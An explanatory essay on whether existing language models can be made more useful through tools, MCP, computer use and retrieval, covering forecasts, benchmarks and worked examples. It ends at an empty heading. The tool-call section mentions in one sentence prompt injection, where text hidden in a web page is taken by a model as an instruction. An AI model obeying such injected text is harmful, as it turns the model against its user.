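# Making existing AI models more useful through tools, document access and memory

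## The argument that existing models are enough to change daily use

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Products such as ChatGPT combine a model with other software, which may let it search the web, read a user's files or keep notes between conversations. Some writers on AI argue that improving this software could change how people use computers day to day, even if nobody ever trained a better model. The claim matters for forecasting because training a leading model is slow and expensive, whereas connecting an old one to a calendar looks like ordinary programming.

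### What a language model does on its own

Training fixes the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it behaves. To answer a question, the model takes in the text so far and uses the weights to compute how likely each possible next token is. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this loop to produce everything the user reads.

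A model's weights do not change during use, so a correction typed on Monday does not alter the model on Tuesday. The model also has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it. It can take into account only the text in its context window, which has limited room for instructions, documents and earlier messages. The software maintains a conversation by resending the earlier messages with each new one, and a new conversation starts without them. A model without tools also cannot act. It can write that it has booked a table, but it cannot make the booking.

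A raw model is also awkward to talk to because it was trained to continue text, and it treats a question as more text to continue. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested davinci, the original large version of OpenAI's GPT-3. When the prompt ended with the word "Answer", the model did well on several standard language tests without any examples to copy. When the researchers deleted that word, usable answers became rare on most of the datasets they tried, even though the model already had the ability to do the tasks.

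### Integration and its borderline cases

Integration means connecting an existing model to software, data or stored notes by known methods, with its weights unchanged or only lightly adjusted. Giving a model a search engine is a clear example. Algorithmic progress means new methods of building or training models that give more ability for the same computing power. A clear case would be a training recipe that reaches the same scores with a tenth of the computation. Much of what made models useful falls somewhere between the two.

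In step-by-step prompting, also called chain of thought, the user asks the model to write out its working before the answer. This helps a great deal with mathematics and does not change the model's weights. Strictly speaking, it is not integration, because it does not connect the model to anything. The distinction matters little, because anyone building an integration can add the request in one line.

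Fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a small, chosen set of data, is harder to classify. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a few thousand well-formed search requests so that it calls a search engine correctly. This counts as making an existing model more useful, because the training is light and serves to connect the model to a tool. But there is no clear point at which training stops being light. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the AI companies were trying to build many skills into their models through further training. Once a company has trained a model heavily to operate a browser, the gain comes from having a new model rather than from giving an existing one access to a browser.

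Training from human feedback falls outside the definition, though it needs so little compute that one could argue for including it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked competing outputs, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. The researchers then adjusted the language model to produce text that this second model would score highly. These training runs took about 65 petaflop/s-days for the largest version, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second). Contractors preferred the tuned model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred a tuned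 model with 1.3 billion weights to the untuned one with 175 billion. Careful prompting closed part of the gap, but the large InstructGPT still won 71% of comparisons against a GPT-3 given worked examples in its prompt. The remaining improvement required further training, using a method that had not previously been applied to such a broad range of tasks, and did not involve outside software or data.

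Reasoning training is the easiest to exclude. Developers reward a model for solving mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers until it works at length before replying, without being asked. The behaviour resembles step-by-step prompting, but it comes from new weights and substantial research.

### Cotra and Piper's case for a frozen GPT-4

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper made the best-known version of the argument in 2023, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. They divided progress in language models into "scale" and "schlep", a Yiddish-derived word for tedious hauling. Scale covers bigger models, more data, more computation and more efficient training. Schlep covers prompting, built-in fact-checking, fine-tuning, tools such as web search and code interpreters, and a lot of ordinary software engineering. They thought scale had produced far more of the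 improvement up to then. But they argued that even if nobody trained anything larger than GPT-4 and training never became more efficient, language models would probably still bring major economic change over the next decade.

Cotra and Piper argued that the default set-up uses a model badly, because the model must commit to each word as it goes, with no chance to revise. Writing out the steps already helped a lot, so they reasoned that a text editor for revising drafts, a private channel for notes, or days to spend on one question should help more. They compared a model to an engine, when what people want is a car. Khan Academy's tutoring program and the interactive documentation of the payments company Stripe both needed a good model, but they also needed a great deal of work unrelated to training one. Cotra and Piper acknowledged the faults of the agents of the day, programs that run a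 model in a loop so that it can choose and take actions. The most famous, Auto-GPT, was unreliable and kept doing more research instead of starting the task. They expected well-funded companies to fix such faults, and thought systems built on GPT-4-class models could be much more useful within five years.

The AI companies did go on to train larger models, so nobody can observe what would have happened if models had stopped improving. Cotra and Piper point out that step-by-step prompting works only on sufficiently large models and helps stronger ones more, just as a scratchpad helps a mathematician more than a six-year-old. That is a good reason to expect scale and schlep to reinforce each other, but it is also a reason to suspect that schlep would stop producing gains sooner on a frozen model than on an improving one. Their schlep also includes fine-tuning and training from human feedback,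 so the claim that integration alone would suffice is stronger than the one they defended.

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the management professor Ethan Mollick said that even if AI development stopped today, there would still be ten years of disruption while people worked out what to do with the technology.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Cotra and Piper's most striking evidence is the difference in uptake between InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT, people could already try InstructGPT in OpenAI's "playground", a web page full of settings such as temperature and frequency penalty, but it drew mostly researchers. ChatGPT put what Cotra and Piper call the same basic technology behind a plain chat box and reached 100 million users within two months. Planned Obsolescence attributes the difference essentially to presentation, user experience and marketing.

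People who built ChatGPT support a good part of this argument. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman told MIT Technology Review that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw capability between the models. His colleague Jan Leike said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that the developer models and ChatGPT were fundamentally the same technology, with perhaps a small difference in the human-feedback training.

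That small difference complicates the comparison. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT (2022) describes a new set of training conversations in which people played both the user and the assistant, mixed with the older InstructGPT data. Liam Fedus, who worked on the model, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect. In one example from the post, both models were asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered as if the visit had happened and wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he died in 1506. This is a single example chosen by the company selling the product, but a newcomer would notice that sort of difference immediately, and a multiple-choice benchmark might not measure it.

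The name InstructGPT covered several models. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs on GPT-3, but Fedus said InstructGPT shared its underlying model with ChatGPT, which came from the later GPT-3.5 series. Both accounts can be true, since Ye and colleagues list text-davinci-001, built on GPT-3, and text-davinci-002, built on a GPT-3.5 base. In their tests, text-davinci-001 was the weakest of the instruction-tuned models on most tasks. The model behind the developer version of ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo, performed about as well as text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model. Leike, quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* report, said people rated text-davinci-003's answers higher although it was not fundamentally more capable. Moving to ChatGPT therefore gave users of the oldest InstructGPT a better model as well as a better interface, but for users of the newest it was much closer to a change of presentation.

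ChatGPT was also free during its research preview. Price, interface, dialogue training and, for some users, the underlying model all changed together, so no one can say how much each contributed to its popularity. Leike told Heaven that the team did not know what was driving it. A clean test would have been to offer an unaltered InstructGPT through the same free chat interface.

The case does support the argument by showing that use can grow enormously while benchmark scores barely move. But it is weak evidence about integration, because the launch post describes no search, file access or memory of past conversations. An easier page and some extra training set ChatGPT apart, and the strict definition excludes the extra training.

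### Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), written after he left OpenAI, covers much of the same ground under the name "unhobbling". He divides AI progress into three parts: more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and unhobbling. He argues that models learn impressive raw abilities but by default cannot apply them because they are hobbled in obvious ways, and that simple fixes make those abilities usable. The fixes he lists in the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* include training from human feedback, step-by-step prompting, tools, longer context windows, and scaffolding, in which a program has models plan, propose and criticise in turn. Context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

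In mid-2024 he thought models were still badly limited because they had no long-term memory, could not use a computer as a person does, and had no information about the company using them. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes into the job, who has read none of the company's documents. He argued that fixing all this would turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague, and might need a base model only somewhat better than GPT-4.

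Aschenbrenner divides algorithmic progress into "within-paradigm" improvements, which produce a better base model for the same computation, and "paradigm-expanding/application-expanding" ones, which release abilities the base model already has. He calls the second kind "unhobbling". Cotra and Piper classify efficient training as scale and nearly everything on his unhobbling list as "schlep". Aschenbrenner also uses the word "schlep", but for the work of changing a firm's workflows and building the infrastructure around a model. The same technique can therefore count as evidence that no new algorithms are needed or that algorithms are improving fast, depending on whose categories a reader uses.

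| Technique | Strict definition | Planned Obsolescence | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search or a code interpreter | Integration | Schlep | Unhobbling |
| Step-by-step prompting | Neither | Schlep | Unhobbling |
| Training from human feedback | Algorithmic progress | Schlep | Unhobbling |
| More efficient main training | Algorithmic progress | Scale | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Changing a firm's workflows | Neither | Schlep | Schlep |

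Measured gains also mix the effects of integration and further training. Situational Awareness cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates models, on tasks that require a model to act over several steps. The GPT-4 base model completed 5% of them, GPT-4 as released 20%, and the best later set-up nearly 40%. All three used the same base model, but the rise from 5% to 20% came from further training, and the rise to nearly 40% came from a mix of more training, tools and scaffolding. Some researchers convert such improvements into a compute-equivalent gain, the multiple of training compute that would have produced the same improvement, but this conversion does not separate the effects of training from those of tools and scaffolding either.

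### Four premises

Without the competing vocabularies, the case for integration rests on four claims. Each could fail while the others hold.

1. Models hold abilities that users cannot reach. The usual name for this gap between what existing systems can do and what people get from them is capability overhang. The davinci result is a small, clean instance. The claim is weaker where the ability was never there. Patel reports in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that he spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These are short tasks with text going in and text coming out, which ought to suit a language model perfectly. He scored the models of the time at five out of ten.

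2. The missing parts are known engineering. Patel's main objection lands here. An employee becomes useful by practising, noticing mistakes and picking up an employer's tastes, whereas a model keeps the abilities it arrived with. He compares written instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and handing the next pupil some notes. If he is right, memory in the full sense is an unsolved research problem, and a file of notes is a poor substitute for it. He guessed that if progress stopped in June 2025, under a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. That would still be a vast change, and daily habits can shift a long way without anyone losing a job, so his disagreement with Cotra and Piper is narrower than it first sounds. The Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken, whom Patel quotes in order to disagree with him, expected automation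 of white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled. But Bricken's reason was that data on those tasks is easy to collect, presumably to train on, which already goes beyond integration.

3. Those parts ship faster and more cheaply than new models. A tool connection needs no giant training run, so the cost half of this is plausible. Speed is more doubtful. Mollick told Fortune (2026) that he found it weird to see AI companies building consulting arms to help customers deploy their models, when models as good as advertised should be able to help with deployment themselves. Situational Awareness raises a related possibility: fitting a middling model into a business may take so long that a much better one, needing far less fitting, arrives before the work is finished.

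4. Less effort per use changes habits. ChatGPT's first two months are the main exhibit, with all the confusions already described. The premise is most believable for things people would do often if they were easy, such as asking a quick question or finding an old document. Where the output is not good enough, convenience does little. Patel could already get a model to rewrite his transcripts, and he went on paying a person to do it, because the person learned what he liked.

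## Tool use: how a model searches, calculates and operates software

A language model only produces text, so it can search the web or move a meeting only if another program reads that text and acts on it. This program, called the harness, supplies the model's context, runs its tools and controls when the model stops. A tool call is structured text that the harness treats as a request to run something, rather than as part of the reply to the user. Models use calculators, search engines and whole desktops this way.

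### The tool-call cycle

1. The harness puts a description of each available tool into the context window, alongside the user's message. The description gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on what it does, and the parameters it needs, such as a date or a search phrase.
2. The model produces tokens as usual. If a tool would help, those tokens spell out a request, with the tool's name and a value for each parameter. The model can also answer directly and call nothing.
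3. The harness recognises the request, checks it and runs the matching code. That code holds the passwords and does the actual searching or booking.
4. The harness adds the result to the context window.
5. The harness runs the model again on the longer text. The model then either writes another request or replies to the user.

In the second step, the model chooses one tool or none based on the user's request and the tools' descriptions, a choice that *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) writes as a function of those two inputs. The code behind a tool doesn't affect the choice, so a good tool with a vague description may go unused. In the fourth step, results enter the same context window as the user's instructions, so the model can mistake text hidden in a web page for an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection.

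### Booking an hour in two calendars

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 Anna asks her assistant to find an hour on Thursday afternoon when she and Ben are both free, and to book it. The harness has supplied today's date and two tools. One lists a person's events between two times, and the other creates an event. The model needs both calendars first, so it writes two requests:

```
list_events(person="Anna", from="2026-12-10 13:00", to="2026-12-10 18:00")
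list_events(person="Ben",  from="2026-12-10 13:00", to="2026-12-10 18:00")
```

Real systems mostly use a data format called JSON, but the content is the same. The harness sends both requests to the calendar service and pastes in the replies. Anna is busy from 13:00 to 14:30 and from 16:00 to 16:30. Ben is busy from 14:00 to 15:00 and from 17:30 to 18:00.

On its second run the model works out the gaps. Anna is free from 14:30 to 16:00 and from 16:30 to 18:00, and Ben from 13:00 to 14:00 and from 15:00 to 17:30. They share two free hours, one starting at 15:00 and one at 16:30. The model takes the earlier one:

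```
create_event(title="Anna and Ben", from="2026-12-10 15:00",
             to="2026-12-10 16:00", guests=["Ben"])
```

A carefully designed harness asks Anna to confirm before it makes this call, because the call books the meeting and sends Ben an invitation. Once she agrees, the service returns a confirmation. The model then runs a third time and writes to Anna that the meeting is booked.

The job took three tool calls and three runs of the model. Calendar programs have compared lists of times for decades, and a developer could leave that part to ordinary code here too. The model contributed by turning a casual sentence into exact parameters, but the job could also go wrong at that step. Without today's date, the model could not know which Thursday Anna meant. If Ben worked abroad and his calendar returned local times, the same steps would book the wrong hour and produce no error message.

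### Teaching models to call tools

Early tool use needed special training. For *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser by writing commands for actions such as running a search, following a link or saving a passage to quote. Contractors demonstrated the task, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors also compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to improve the model further, much as with InstructGPT.

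*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) needed much less human labour. The researchers started with a handful of demonstrations for each of several tools, including a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text. The researchers ran those calls and kept only the ones whose results made the next words easier for the model to predict. In a sentence about 20% of 2,350 people, for instance, a calculator call helps the model predict "470", but a calendar lookup does not. They then fine-tuned the model on the text with the useful calls left in. The resulting model was often competitive with much larger ones. Other researchers have since tried to express this gain in terms of training compute.

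A current model can usually call a tool it has never seen before, using only the tool's description, because its developer has trained it on many others. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives the model a practice task in real or simulated software, checks the outcome automatically, and adjusts the weights towards whatever worked. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) describes the progress of models that operate a computer screen. Two years earlier, such models struggled to click in the right place, and developers drew labels over the screen or added a second model to find the buttons. Training on screenshots paired with the true positions of buttons and menus largely removed that problem. Developers then built large collections of practice environments, and later worked on speed. In *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues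 (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents on a mixture of screen actions and direct calls to software.

This training makes it harder to distinguish connecting a model to tools from improving the model itself. Even a simple calendar connection works on the first try only because someone has already paid to train the model on other tools. If a model's training stopped today, it would keep that general skill, and people could go on connecting new services to it for years. This might not work for tools unlike any the model practised on.

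### One standard instead of 500 connectors

Until recently, a company that wanted its assistant to work with outside services wrote a separate connector for each one. Connecting 10 assistants to 50 services this way takes 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. If each assistant and service implements a common standard once, 10 + 50 = 60 implementations are enough, and adding another service takes one more implementation instead of ten more connectors. In practice, nobody would have written all 500 connectors. The large assistants would have connected only to the popular services, so the standard mostly benefits small services and small assistants that would otherwise have had no connection.

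The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the widely adopted standard for connecting assistants to tools. A service runs a program called an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters. The assistant fetches the list and places it in the model's context window. When the model writes a tool call, the assistant forwards it to the server, which runs it and returns the result.

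Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. In December 2025 it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also backed the fund, so the main competitors had settled on one standard within about a year. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. The foundation's project page, *Model Context Protocol*, lists 17,327 contributors and 3,688 contributing organisations.

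A large revision of MCP followed in July 2026. Running MCP at scale used to require either sending a user's later requests back to the same machine or sharing information between machines (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). Each request now carries everything needed to process it, so any machine can take it. The revision also lets a server answer a slow request with a reference number that the assistant can check later, and it guarantees at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed. Large companies tend to wait for changes like these before adopting a technology.

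Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the best first-hand figures on MCP use. By August 2026, ChatGPT users' MCP calls were at 98 times their January level, having more than doubled that month. The email service Resend passed a million calls in a month. At Railway, which hosts software for developers, daily MCP users grew more than 500% between July and August.

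The foundation exists to promote the protocol, and it gives no absolute number for January, which may have been small. It also counts calls rather than users, and preparing for one meeting can take separate calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive. Still, these caveats are unlikely to account for a 98-fold rise in seven months. MCP was already fourteen months old in January, so nearly all of this use came long after the technology was available. Over the same period, OpenAI was changing how ChatGPT users find and use connected tools, which probably mattered at least as much as the protocol.

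### Calling a service or operating its screen

Many programs have no MCP server or public programming interface (API). A model can still operate them as a person would, through computer use, which is the tool-call cycle with a mouse and keyboard as the tools. The harness sends a screenshot, the model writes an action such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type, and the harness carries it out and takes another screenshot.

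An API seems faster than a screen agent. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) points out that one call can often replace a series of screen actions. In Anna's case, a single request created the event, whereas a screen agent would have had to open the calendar, find Thursday, click on 15:00, type a title, add Ben and save. In *AXIS*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found screen agents slow and unreliable and proposed trying the API first.

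The evidence on reliability is more mixed. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same starting files and automatic checks. Some agents could use only the screen. Others could use only a ready-made set of commands for each application, and could not write their own code to get round its limits. The best screen agent, running GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command agent completed 48.2%, although it ran the newer GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.4, the command agent completed 24.3%.

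The command agent did worse because so many commands were missing. The original set could satisfy only 37.6% of the final checks. When Zhou and colleagues added the missing commands, success rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, well above the best screen agent. They used the final checks to find out what was missing, so 69.3% is an upper bound rather than what a company could expect from installing such a set. In the 80 failed attempts they examined for each agent, gaps and faults in the command set caused 93.8% of the command agent's failures. The screen agent failed mostly by getting a sequence of operations wrong (61.3%), and otherwise by not finding the right control. GPT-5.4 also took longer on the screen, averaging 456 seconds a task compared with 254 with commands.

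A model therefore does better with commands than with the screen when the set of commands is complete, and worse when it has gaps. If both offer the same operations, the choice may make little difference to success. Aggarwal and Welleck built a screen version and a text version of the same software for four competition tasks, which included finding a way through simulated buildings and marking objects in video. The same model's scores on the two versions were within four points of each other on every task, and the screen version scored higher on two. The tasks are unusual and far from office work, but they isolate the effect of the interface.

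Products can give a model both screen control and MCP tools. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) reports that adding the tools generally raised accuracy and cut the number of steps, but helped less on very complex tasks that needed several tools together.

### What computer use can do now

The usual test of computer use is OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks that take a person a median of about two minutes. People complete 72.4% of them. In early 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 38.1% for its first computer-using agent. By September 2026, models from four companies scored between 78.7% and 86.1% on a corrected version of the test (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026, *cua-speedrun*). The way models connected to the computer hardly changed in that time, with screenshots as input and mouse and keyboard actions as output. Harnesses improved somewhat, but most of the rise must have come from better-trained models.

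Models can now also operate software at roughly a person's pace, at least on short tasks, although a person still has to describe the task and check the result. On 50 representative OSWorld tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work, Aggarwal and colleagues measured a score of 90.8% for GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, which took about 90 seconds per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6%, took 127 seconds per task and cost about 11 cents per task.

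Making each step faster does not always make the whole task faster. An earlier model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 492 seconds a task when it reasoned little and 268 when it reasoned more, because with little reasoning it kept repeating actions that had already failed. When the researchers cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to under 30 milliseconds, agents sometimes took the screenshot before the program had reacted. In one case GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested a new screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

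Longer jobs are harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long jobs, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim on an old company portal. It has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, react to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Scores have risen quickly since the test appeared in June 2026. The later figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement and a public leaderboard kept by Steel.dev, and the test conditions differ too much for a strict ranking.

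| System | Jobs finished completely | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original test, June 2026 |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | $15.70 a job; Simular helped to write the test |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | Only the jobs that work offline |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified jobs and grading |

For everyday use, the first column of figures matters more, because an expense claim that is three-quarters complete can't be paid until somebody finds the missing quarter. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per job, down from about 75 for its previous model, so an agent that finishes would save a person significant time. Agents in the original test failed because they forgot instructions, missed new messages and guessed when they should have asked, and seldom because of clicking. Those faults are common to long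 tasks in general.

### Too many tools

MCP makes it easy for developers to add tools, but every tool's description takes up room in the context window. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a set-up in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 each, before the user had typed anything. Other set-ups passed 134,000. A window of a million tokens can hold that, but at OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million input tokens, 55,000 tokens cost 55 cents each time the model runs. Anna's booking took three runs, so descriptions of that length would have cost $1.65, unless the harness used the separate rates for stored text.

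Models also choose the wrong tool more often when they have more tools to choose from. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small models with lists of 10, 50 and 100 tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly 98.4% of the time from 10 tools and about 88% of the time from 100, and the other two models' accuracy fell by similar amounts. These models are old now, and stronger ones probably do better, but the pattern isn't limited to these three. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) gathers several studies in which accuracy falls as the catalogue grows or as similar tools are added, including one with up to 11,100 MCP tools.

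When several tools would do equally well, the wording of their descriptions can determine which one the model uses. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which editing descriptions raised a tool's use more than tenfold. If two restaurant-booking services connect to the same assistant, the one with the better-written description may get most of the bookings. Companies already tailor their web pages to search engines, and they will probably tailor their tool descriptions to models too.

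Malformed requests are the other common failure. The harness can prevent some of them by restricting the model to tokens that fit the required format. It can also return an error message so the model can try again. A request that is valid but wrong is worse, because the service carries it out and reports success. If Anna's company employs two Bens, the wrong one may get the invitation. *The 99% Success Paradox* reports that Anthropic named wrong tools and incorrect parameters as the most common failures in 2025, especially where tools had similar names.

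The obvious remedy is to show the model fewer tools. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), a program compares the user's request with 121 tool descriptions and places only the closest matches in the context window. The search took under a tenth of a second and cut the tokens used for descriptions by more than 99%. When the program fetched a single tool, it was the right one 92.1% of the time. In the other 7.9% of cases, the model never saw the tool it needed, which is a reason to fetch several. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found, however, that enlarging a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy. Near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamics calculators with slightly different assumptions, pushed the right tool out of the search results. Even when the right tool was retrieved, the similar ones made the model more likely to pick the wrong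 tool or invent a parameter.

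## Document access and memory: how a model gets information about its user

A model has no information about its user except what the harness places in its context window. The user's mail, files and past conversations are usually too large to include in full. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), which explains how Google's assistant uses personal data, says that one person's emails and photos often exceed Gemini 3's million-token window by orders of magnitude. So a program has to choose what to include. It can compare each item with the request, as it does when picking a few tools from a long catalogue.

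### Retrieval in four steps

Retrieval means finding relevant passages in a store of documents and placing them in the context window. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

1. A program splits each document into short passages called chunks. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, a test of models on full-length novels, used chunks of 512 tokens, or about a page.
2. A second, smaller model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more. This embedding model gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The program stores the vectors, so it does this work only once per document.
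3. When the user asks something, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the program scores each chunk against it.
4. The program pastes the best-scoring chunks into the context window beside the question. Du and colleagues used the top three.

The usual score is cosine similarity. For a question with vector *q* and a chunk with vector *d*, each made of *n* numbers, it is

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q_1d_1+q_2d_2+\dots+q_nd_n}{\sqrt{q_1^2+\dots+q_n^2}\;\sqrt{d_1^2+\dots+d_n^2}}$$

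The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions of the two vectors and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means that only their directions affect the score. Two vectors pointing the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Suppose Anna asks when the guarantee on her boiler runs out, and the embedding model represents each text with only three numbers. Her question becomes (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

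| Passage in Anna's files | Vector | Top of the fraction | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler guarantee | (1, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 3 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| Plumber's invoice | (8, 0, 0) | 16 + 0 + 0 = 16 | 8 | 16 / (3 × 8) = 0.67 |
| Holiday booking | (1, 2, −2) | 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 | 3 | 0 / (3 × 3) = 0 |

The guarantee wins, although the invoice has the larger number on top, because the invoice's vector is also much longer.

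The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it contains the answer. If Anna replaced her boiler last year, the old guarantee may score as high as the new one. A chunk boundary may also fall between "five years from" and the date. The model then receives a plausible passage that does not answer the question, with no sign that a better one exists.

### One search, many searches or the whole file

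A developer can avoid the search by putting the whole document into a long context window. Alternatively, the developer can give the model a search tool and let it search, read the results and search again in different words. Researchers call this agentic retrieval.

Du and colleagues compared all three methods on 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels. The English novels averaged more than 250,000 tokens. They removed every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book, to stop models answering from memory of their training data. The single search supplied three chunks totaling 1,536 tokens, about 0.6% of an average English novel. The repeated search allowed up to eight requests.

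| Model | One search | Repeated search | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 47.6% | 64.8% | Most books did not fit |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8% | 40.3% | Most books did not fit |

All the models scored between 43.5% and 52.3% when they could search only once. They all succeeded or all failed on two-thirds of the questions. A better model made little difference, because it could not use a passage that the search had missed. When the models could search repeatedly, at least one of them answered 72.6% of the questions that they had all failed with a single search.

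The model matters much more when it searches repeatedly, because it has to judge when it has found enough. DeepSeek-R1 did worse when it searched repeatedly than when it searched once. Du and colleagues found that overconfidence hurt models in repeated searches by making them stop too early, though in a single search it sometimes led to a lucky guess.

When the book fit in the context window, supplying the whole text scored on average 4.4 percentage points higher than repeated search and 10.9 points higher than a single search. But GPT-4.1 mini gained almost nothing from having the whole text. It used its context window far less effectively than GPT-4.1, although the two windows were the same length.

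Accuracy also fell as the books got longer. Du and colleagues found that scores on all books of up to a million tokens were lower than scores on books of up to 128,000 tokens, by 6.8 points when the model searched once, 5.5 when it searched repeatedly and 6.3 when it read the whole book. The larger group includes the short books, so the drop on the long ones alone was bigger. Some models given a very long text stopped following a simple instruction about how to format the answer. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models use material at the start and end of a long context better than material in the middle, and that the length they can use well is far below the advertised length.

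The decline is not inevitable. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, held steady at every length. *LongR* (2026) reports that a model trained specifically to reason over long texts beat both single and repeated retrieval on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents. One of the search systems it beat, a small model, scored only 28.4%, so the result may not carry over to leading models. Still, a model has to be trained to use a long context window well, whereas anyone can add a search tool to a finished model.

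Searching a document costs less than having the model read all of it. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price, a 250,000-token novel costs $2.50 each time the model reads it, while three chunks cost about 1.5 cents. The gap narrows when somebody asks many questions about one file, because stored text is charged at a lower rate. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports that in earlier work, long context was usually more accurate than searching but much more expensive. It also mentions hybrid systems that choose a method based on how hard the question is, and cites a 2025 comparison in which a well-tuned single search matched elaborate pipelines when both could use the same number of tokens.

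A model cannot read everything in a large enough collection. *AgenticRAG* (2026) tested retrieval on 5,650 long web pages averaging 16,000 tokens each, or about 90 million tokens. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tools to search the collection, open a page, find text within it and summarise what it had read. The model's first-choice page was right about 49.6% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the best embedding model on its own. GPT-5 mini reached 43.5% with the same tools. Ordinary software around an existing model therefore produced a large gain, but searching this way uses much more computation than comparing vectors, and half the first choices were still wrong.

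According to *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, studies comparing retrieval with long context contradict each other. Some of the disagreement is probably because the studies tested different tasks. In one study the paper cites, letting a model navigate an organised collection worked better than plain retrieval when the collection covered a single subject, but not when the questions required scattered facts. A sensible rule for now is to give the model a single contract in full, but have it search a mailbox repeatedly.

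Most users never choose how information enters a model's context window, because the product handles this automatically. When someone asks Gemini for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, the model searches recent email for the booking, looks up past restaurant reservations, and combines what it finds in its context window. Google calls this "context packing". ChatGPT turns any pasted text of more than 10,000 characters into an attachment, partly to keep it from filling the window, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

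### Notes that the assistant writes itself

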